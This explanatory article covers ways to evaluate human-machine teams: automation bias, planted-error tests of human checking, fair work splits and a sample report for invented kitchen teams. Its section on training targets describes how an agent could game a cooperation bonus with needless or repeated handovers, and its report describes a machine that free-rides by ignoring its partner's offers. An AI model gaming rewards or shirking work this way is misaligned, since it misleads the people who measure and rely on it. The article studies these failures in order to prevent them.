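| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead people to "fall asleep at the wheel" and make worse decisions. But recruiters' accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between the two imperfect AIs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher, a borderline significant difference.

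The difference in time is much clearer, but it comes mostly from the weaker AI, which led recruiters to spend ten seconds more per application than recruiters without AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent about a second less than those without AI, which is well within chance, and clicked on about as much information. Neither time nor clicks therefore show that the better AI caused social loafing here.

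Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had always followed the better AI. They were right 74 per cent of the time, so overruling it lowered their accuracy overall. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways, including whether the AI was said to perform "very well" or "well", so it is unclear which difference the recruiters responded to. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would.

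The table's figures imply that recruiters corrected about half of the better AI's errors but overruled about a fifth of its correct recommendations. For the weaker AI, the same arithmetic implies that recruiters corrected about 95 per cent of its errors, which is implausible because they were right only 72 per cent of the time when working alone. These estimates are therefore rough, but they show why an evaluator should count both the errors people accept and the correct advice they reject.

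### Wrong answers from chatbots and other AI systems

Commission errors can be much larger than the loss in the circuit-board experiment. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments. In the first, some people worked without AI, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

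People who used a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. With wrong advice, their accuracy fell to about 31 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had made errors. Because chatbot users were compared with unaided people, this is strong evidence that wrong advice displaced correct answers some users would have reached alone.

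Some striking results come from studies that did not test how people perform without suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The experiment shows how strongly the suggestions influenced the radiologists but not how they would have done without any.

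*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in real practice, in which doctors' notes showed no detectable difference with or without the chatbot's help. Its researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, and their similarity does not show whether the doctors would have caught a mistake.

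People may also do more when they work with a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people using remote controls made more control actions with an AI teammate than in all-human teams, but the teams with AI did worse. The researchers think people were trying to make up for the AI's perceived shortcomings. An evaluator who measured only activity would have mistaken the extra actions for a greater contribution.

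### Loafing, misplaced trust or a sensible saving of effort

A person who misses a planted error may be loafing because a teammate shares the job. They may overestimate the machine's accuracy. Or they may know how accurate it is and judge that further checking is not worth the effort.

Dell'Acqua offers a simple model of the last possibility. A correct decision is worth 1, and checking costs $C$ but always leads to the correct decision. If $e$ is the probability that relying on the machine's recommendation would be a mistake, checking pays only when

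$$e > C$$

If checking a recommendation lowers the recruiter's reward by 0.1, the recruiter should check one that has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong but accept one with a 5 per cent chance. A better AI produces more recommendations that are not worth checking. The few errors among them go uncorrected, so the team's accuracy can fall even though the recruiter is acting sensibly. The effort saved may still not be worth it to the employer, who bears the consequences of the errors.

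This model does not fit the circuit-board results well. After three blocks, students in the robot group had searched for about an hour without finding a missed defect, because there were none. Anyone trying to save effort had good reason to search faster than the students working alone. The robot group spent just as long and still found fewer defects, so if they saved effort, it must have been by paying less attention.

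Adding three groups to the circuit-board experiment would help to separate the explanations:

- *Workers with the same marked boards but no teammate.* The evaluator describes the marks as an incomplete inspection record and pays everyone the same for each catch. If these workers miss as many defects as the robot group, the loss is not social loafing.
- *Workers who know the robot's true miss rate.* If they catch more than the robot group, misplaced trust caused part of the loss.
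- *Workers who know the miss rate and earn more per catch.* If the extra pay raises their catch rate further, they had been holding back effort that did not seem worthwhile.

The first group is the most important because it keeps the unmarked defects just as rare and removes only the teammate. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish loafing from the low-prevalence effect.

Existing studies make only some of these comparisons. Shaw and Nave found that paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each answer reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not remove it. Effort therefore seems to matter, but the feedback also showed people that the chatbot makes mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether they had followed wrong advice to save effort or because they trusted the chatbot too much.

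In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. People made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value, which suggests that they avoided the extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, which is consistent with trust playing a part.

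*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They may be deferring to save effort, but they may also do so because they cannot tell whether the output is right.

Some evidence suggests that people feel more responsible when their teammate is a machine than when it is a person. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They assigned themselves 48 points of responsibility out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a person. The study measured how people assign responsibility, not how hard they work, but the result makes it risky to assume that people loaf with a machine as they do with a colleague.

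The evidence that people accept wrong advice is much stronger than the evidence that loafing is the cause. An evaluator who finds a low catch rate can report that the person's checking was ineffective, but needs further comparisons to explain why.

### How many errors to plant

A few planted errors are not enough to judge one person. The next table gives exact 95 per cent confidence intervals for someone who catches 60 per cent of them.

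| Errors planted | Errors caught | Range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15–95% |
| 20 | 12 | 36–81% |
| 50 | 30 | 45–74% |

A perfect result on five errors proves little, because a person who catches only 55 per cent of errors on average would catch all five about one time in twenty.

Planting more errors gives a better estimate but makes the machine less reliable, which may change how people treat it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents for a successful diagram. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

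To plant 20 errors while keeping the machine's error rate at 5 per cent, an evaluator needs 400 items that the machine could get wrong. If that would take too long, it is better to plant a few errors for each of many people and judge them as a group. The number of people matters most here because the circuit-board results suggest that some may catch nearly all the errors while others catch very few.

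The planted errors should resemble the machine's real mistakes and be neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected 82 per cent of misspelt or invented values, 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules. A test with only the hardest errors would make attentive people look careless, so people working alone should be given the same errors for comparison.

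### When to plant them and how to avoid alerting people

The first errors should come after the machine has been correct for long enough to affect how people work. A few items may not be enough. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. In the circuit-board experiment, the robot made no mistakes on the first 240 images.

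Once someone notices an error, they may check more carefully. Their response to the first planted error therefore best shows how they were working before the test, and the evaluator should analyse it separately. To find out whether checking declines over a session, the evaluator can randomly assign people to get their first error early or late. The evaluator should spread later errors among correct work and give no feedback on them, since a run of failures can reveal the test.

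In real work, before anyone uses the result, the evaluator must also remove any planted errors that people missed. People can agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen, and the solo group should get the same warning. Regular testing may make people better at checking. Airport security systems, for example, insert fake threats into X-ray images to help screeners detect real ones, which are extremely rare. The test results therefore apply to workplaces that keep planting errors, and people may check less well in workplaces that don't.

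A person who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the evaluator needs two rates:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{wrong items accepted}}{\text{all wrong items}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{correct items rejected}}{\text{all correct items}}$$

Suppose a machine produces 100 items, five of them wrong. One person catches four of the errors and rejects two correct items, and another catches all five and rejects 40 correct items. The second person has the better miss rate, but someone would have to recheck 45 items to find the five errors.

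## Deciding whether an unequal split is a fault

A restaurant manager might accept every measurement so far and still see no problem, because Team B delivered six soups, just as Team A did, and customers don't care who placed the onions. On this view, the score was the right measure.

The argument holds only while conditions stay the same. Team B's person makes five soups alone and six with the machine's help. Suppose the person is tired one evening and could make only two alone. With the same help, the team makes three, and its score falls from 120 to 60. The next table shows what would happen to each team if the person were this tired or the machine broke down. It assumes the machine does not change its behaviour to help a tired person, and a person without a machine does as well as in the solo test.

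| Team | Normal round | Tired person | Broken machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| C | 120 | 120 | 60 |

Team B depends heavily on its person and Team C on its machine, but their normal scores don't show this. A beginner who can make two soups alone would also score 60 with Team B's machine, so a manager who bought more of these machines because of the 120 points could be disappointed. The 60 points for Team C after a breakdown may be too high, because someone who has left the cooking to a machine for months may no longer manage three soups alone.

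### When the split does not matter

If a machine scrubs pots all night while the staff sleep, it does all the work, and nobody would want the scrubbing split more evenly. The manager's argument is right about chores like this, as long as the result is easy to check and nobody needs to keep the skill.

An idle partner may also have little to add. Mieczkowski and colleagues estimate how much faster a group would work if its idle member joined in, using a version of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science:

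$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f(i)/s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\min(p, b_i)}{\min(p-1, b_i)}$$

Here $f(i)$ is the fraction of the work in step $i$, $p$ is the number of people including the idle one, and $b_i$ is the number who can do step $i$ at once. If five people share two sinks, the fifth adds nothing to the washing. If half of a pair's work is at a stove with room for one and half is at a counter with room for two, $S$ is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33, so the idle partner's help would cut the time by a quarter. With room for two at both, it would cut the time by half.

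People's judgments of idleness roughly follow this logic. In *Many Hands Don't Always Make Light Work* (Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues, 2024), 286 people looked at pictures of dinner parties where one guest stayed seated while the others washed dishes or prepared a salad. They found the idle guest's behaviour less acceptable when there was more work to do and when fewer people were doing it. *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task efficiency* (2025) extended this to four experiments with 1,124 people and also varied the number of tools. The formula predicted judgments better than simpler rules that left out some of these factors. The participants judged human guests in imagined scenes and did none of the work themselves, so they may be more forgiving than someone working beside an idle machine.

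### Telling specialisation from free-riding

An evaluator can slow one partner down and watch whether the other steps in. Researchers on human teams call stepping in back-up behaviour, which *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes as voluntary help for a teammate when the workload seems badly distributed. The help can mean giving advice, assisting with a task or finishing it. In the kitchen, the evaluator could ask the person to stop fetching onions for a minute at random times, then compare how many onions the machine places in those minutes and in ordinary ones. A machine that usually serves but starts fetching onions when they run short is behaving like a specialist. If it could reach the onions and does nothing, free-riding is more likely. Slowing the machine tests the person in the same way.

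A partner may also fail to step in because it has not noticed the problem, as in most of the initiative failures that Wu and colleagues examined. This still hurts the team, but it needs a different remedy. Extra activity is not always useful either, as the remote-control experiment in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* showed, so the evaluator should check that stepping in improves the result.

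It also matters who chose the split. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, distinguishes delegation by the human, by the agent and by both together. A person who tells the machine to handle the onions has chosen a division of labour, while a person who fetches every onion because the machine ignores the ones on the counter has been forced into one. But a free choice doesn't rule out free-riding, because someone who wants to avoid work can choose to leave it all to the machine.

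The most direct test is to try a different split. If Team B made eight soups instead of six when its machine did more, the old split was reducing its output by two soups. Even if the team still made six, the new split would be better if it took 18 human steps instead of 33, unless the person prefers the extra work. Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that in conversations with AI agents, the user's effort should go into improving the result rather than into work the agent has needlessly passed on.

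When a trial is impractical, the layout of the workplace gives some indication of whether dividing the jobs is faster. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to the cooking game Overcooked. If there is only one pot or a narrow passage, two cooks who each make whole soups will often wait for each other, so dividing the jobs should be faster. If there is plenty of room, each cook can do everything. Trained agents tended to specialise more where the formula predicted little benefit from working in parallel. But in larger kitchens, they often specialised even when making whole soups separately would have been faster in theory. So a machine that settles into one job may not have found the best division of labour.

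The same study measures specialisation with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares how often each partner performs each kind of action. For two partners whose actions have the distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, it is

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_1 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_2 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_1 + P_2)$$

where $D$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if both partners perform the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no actions in common. It ignores how much each partner does. Using the six counted steps, Team D scores 1 because its machine only fetches dishes and its person does everything else. The machine is a perfect specialist by this measure, but it leaves 83 per cent of the work to the person.

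### What people like in a machine partner

People don't judge a machine partner by the score alone. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two AI agents from a pool of eight, and rated both agents' teamwork. The researchers correlated these ratings with the team's final score and with measures taken when the agents played without people. One agent played at random, so they repeated the analysis without it.

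| Measure | Correlation with rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| How closely players' moves are linked | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Final score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The final score predicted ratings only weakly, even though participants earned an extra dollar for each point they averaged. But how the measures compare depends on whether the random agent is included. Without it, the final score did slightly better than the agent's score with a copy of itself, and about as well as the rate of bad discards. The best remaining measure accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in ratings, and its correlation is based on a curved fit, which can match the data more closely than the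 straight lines used for the others.

Siu and colleagues also estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in bad discards would lower an agent's rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. But no agent except the random one made such discards in more than about 0.5 per cent of its moves, so this estimate goes well beyond the data. Other evidence supports the general point. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses after an agent played a card came when the agent should have known that the card was unplayable.

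Hanabi players take turns, so neither can leave all the moves to the other. The study shows that people care about more than the score, but it does not show how they feel about doing most of the work.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) come closer to that question in *Controllable Complementarity*, where people playing Overcooked could influence which jobs their machine partner did. Before some rounds, 116 participants could encourage, discourage or leave neutral two of the machine's jobs, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In other rounds, the researchers set these preferences at random and either showed or hid them. Participants rated the partner they controlled as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two. Compared with hidden settings, control raised both ratings by a little more than one extra delivered dish did. Most people also chose the controllable partner for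 their final round.

The researchers adjusted for the score statistically, so higher scores are unlikely to explain the whole preference. But in their first experiment, where 59 people compared two partners without controls, preferences followed the score. People may prefer the better-scoring partner when they have nothing else to choose by.

In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when another setting scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as a preference for predictable partners. People may also have wanted a job of their own, or not known which settings worked best after only three rounds. Whichever explanation is right, people chose to divide the jobs, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that they want half of every job.

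Researchers can also ask participants about the division of work. The questionnaire in *Beyond Partner Diversity* covered work balance, fluency, trust and satisfaction, but the published chart averages the four. A pleasant partner that does little could still get a respectable average, so work balance needs a separate score. The study also made the game wait until every player had chosen an action, so the machines couldn't do more of the work just by acting faster.

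### What people consider a fair share

Giving each partner the same number of tasks is only one way to divide work fairly. In *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020) propose two others: giving each partner equally many tasks that they are good at, and giving each the same mix of jobs. In their experiment, 30 people sorted objects with a robot. The task combined arithmetic, which suited the robot, with handling the objects, which suited the person. Fairness ratings were 27 per cent higher when the robot also handled objects as fast as it could than when it only did arithmetic. The lead author concludes in a summary that visible exertion matters more than how tasks are distributed. But the robot that showed more effort also took over some of the handling, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exertion from that of task distribution.

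In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Trafton and colleagues, 2021), 95 people watched an animation of two people and a robot preparing a restaurant. Viewers generally agreed that it is fair for everyone to do the same amount of work. But each team member completed six tasks in every version, so the study doesn't show how people react when one member does most of the work. The versions differed in whether both people could use their strengths and whether the robot spent equal time working alongside each of them. Viewers who were asked about one of these kinds of unfairness let the other affect their answers. A low fairness rating is therefore a reason to check the log, but it doesn't measure workload.

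In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022), people who cleared a table with pairs of robots gave higher ratings to robots that divided the tasks or the effort fairly than to robots that only made their plans easy to read. The reported statistics imply that only 11 people took part in this comparison.

Having too little to do can also feel unfair. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Claure and others in which weaker players thought it unfair to play at most 25 per cent of the time, while stronger players thought it fair. When the limit was 33 per cent, both groups thought it fair. The person in Team C, who does 11 per cent of the steps, may feel left out.

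In their own experiments, a robot handed out cookies to decorate in a virtual bakery. When the robot tried to even out how much each partner could use their skills, teams decorated about 19 cookies on average, compared with about 25 when it considered only efficiency. Participants rated both versions as rather unfair, and the most capable wanted more of the work they did best. A second version balanced efficiency with people's preferences, and its overall fairness rating was almost the same as the efficient robot's (5.00 against 4.86 out of 7). The experiments had only six and seven participants, so they can suggest explanations but not settle them. They still give reason to ask the busier partner before calling a split unfair to them.

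### What happens when a measure becomes a training target

If machines learn to idle because the shared reward ignores cooperation, an obvious remedy is to reward cooperation too. Biswas and colleagues tried this with three of the training methods they had tested, FCP, MEP and HSP. They added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the task reward:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \times r_{\text{teaming}}$$

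Over 5 million timesteps of training, constructive interdependence rose with all three methods but barely changed with the ordinary reward. Task performance stayed about the same. The bonus may help agents that stop trying to cooperate because early attempts fail, since it rewards each successful handover immediately.

Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They present the results only as training curves and do not report testing the retrained agents with people. Task performance did not change, so the bonus did no obvious harm. But passing onions across the counter is supposed to be faster than carrying them around it, so the teams should have delivered more soups if the extra handovers had saved much time.

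An agent could earn the bonus with handovers that help nobody. Suppose the machine is standing next to the pot with an onion. It could put the onion in the pot or leave it on the counter for the person to pick up and put in. Only the second choice earns the bonus, and it adds two interactions, one for each partner. If the machine and the person did this with all three onions and the dish, they would need 17 interactions per soup instead of nine. The score would not fall as long as they had time to spare while the soups cooked.

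The two conditions for a constructive interdependence prevent the crudest forms of cheating. The object must end up in a delivered soup, so the machine earns no bonus for covering the counter with unused onions. The exchange also must not loop, so the partners can't collect the bonus repeatedly by passing one onion back and forth. Together, the conditions limit the bonus to a few handovers per delivered soup. But neither requires a handover to save time, so the needless one beside the pot still counts.

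Biswas and colleagues suggest a label for objects that are "passed temporarily". This label could weaken this protection, because an agent in training could learn to hand objects over and take them back just to trigger it.

The size of the bonus also matters. Suppose each soup counts as 20 and each handover as 1, multiplied by the bonus weight. At a weight of 0.3, six soups without handovers earn 120 and five soups with four handovers per soup earn 106, so the agent should prefer the extra soup. At any weight above 1, it would do better to give up a soup for the handovers. Even a weight of 0.3 favours the wrong team when both teams make the same number of soups. Team D, whose machine only puts six dishes on the counter, would earn 121.8, while the evenly split Team A would earn 120.

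One remedy would be to reward only handovers that get the object to its destination sooner than the giver could have carried it there. Developers should also keep some measures, such as the contribution share and the person's effort, out of training so that evaluators have checks the machine hasn't learned to exploit.

Varying the reward may also help. McDonald and Gonzalez trained their controllable agents with bonuses or penalties for the agent's own deliveries, onions and plated soups, and drew new random weights for each round. An agent trained this way can't succeed by always chasing the same action. With the weights set to neutral, these agents delivered more with people than ordinary agents did in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where only one player could perform any of the rewarded actions. The training was meant to make agents adaptable, not to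 share the work fairly, but the result suggests that action counts can be useful in training without becoming a fixed target.

### A completed report for Teams A, B and C

The form below brings the measures together. All its values are invented, and an asterisk marks the new ones. For the planted errors, suppose each person also checks a batch of soups supposedly made by the machine, 20 of which contain a wrong ingredient. People who do the same check without a machine teammate catch 16 of the 20, and all groups reject equally few good soups.

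| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task reward | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Solo baselines in soups, human and machine | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| Human's contribution share | 50% | 92% | 11% |
| Constructive handovers* | 0 | 3, all from the machine | 4, all from the machine |
| Human's offers that the machine ignored* | None made | 8 of 8 | None made |
| Human cost, NASA-TLX from 0 to 100* | 45 | 75 | 15 |
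| Planted errors caught, out of 20* | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Idle partner steps in when the other slows* | Neither is idle | No | Yes |
| Soups when both do as much as they can* | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **Verdict** | **No fault in the split** | **Machine is free-riding** | **Cooking split is acceptable, but the human's checking is not** |

Team A's partners share the work equally, and neither could do much more. They made no handovers, so they could try passing onions across the counter, which might be faster.

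In Team B, the machine did far less than its solo baseline shows it could. The partners are equally capable, so a difference in skill can't justify the split. The machine also ignored every offer and didn't help when the person slowed down, and the team makes two more soups when both partners work. The form doesn't show why the machine idles, but it could be because of its training or a penalty for effort. The split wouldn't be a fault if the person had asked the machine to stay out of the way.

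Team C's person delivered four of the six soups and did nothing else. They could have done more, but the team makes no more soups when they do, because they are slower than the machine and get in its way. They also step in when the machine slows down. It is therefore sensible to leave most of the cooking to the machine, which is better at it.

The checking, however, isn't working, since the person caught only 6 of the 20 planted errors. That result doesn't show that the person is loafing. If the restaurant needs the check, it should find out why the person misses so many errors, or give the job to someone else. If it doesn't need the check, the machine can cook alone and the person can do other work.
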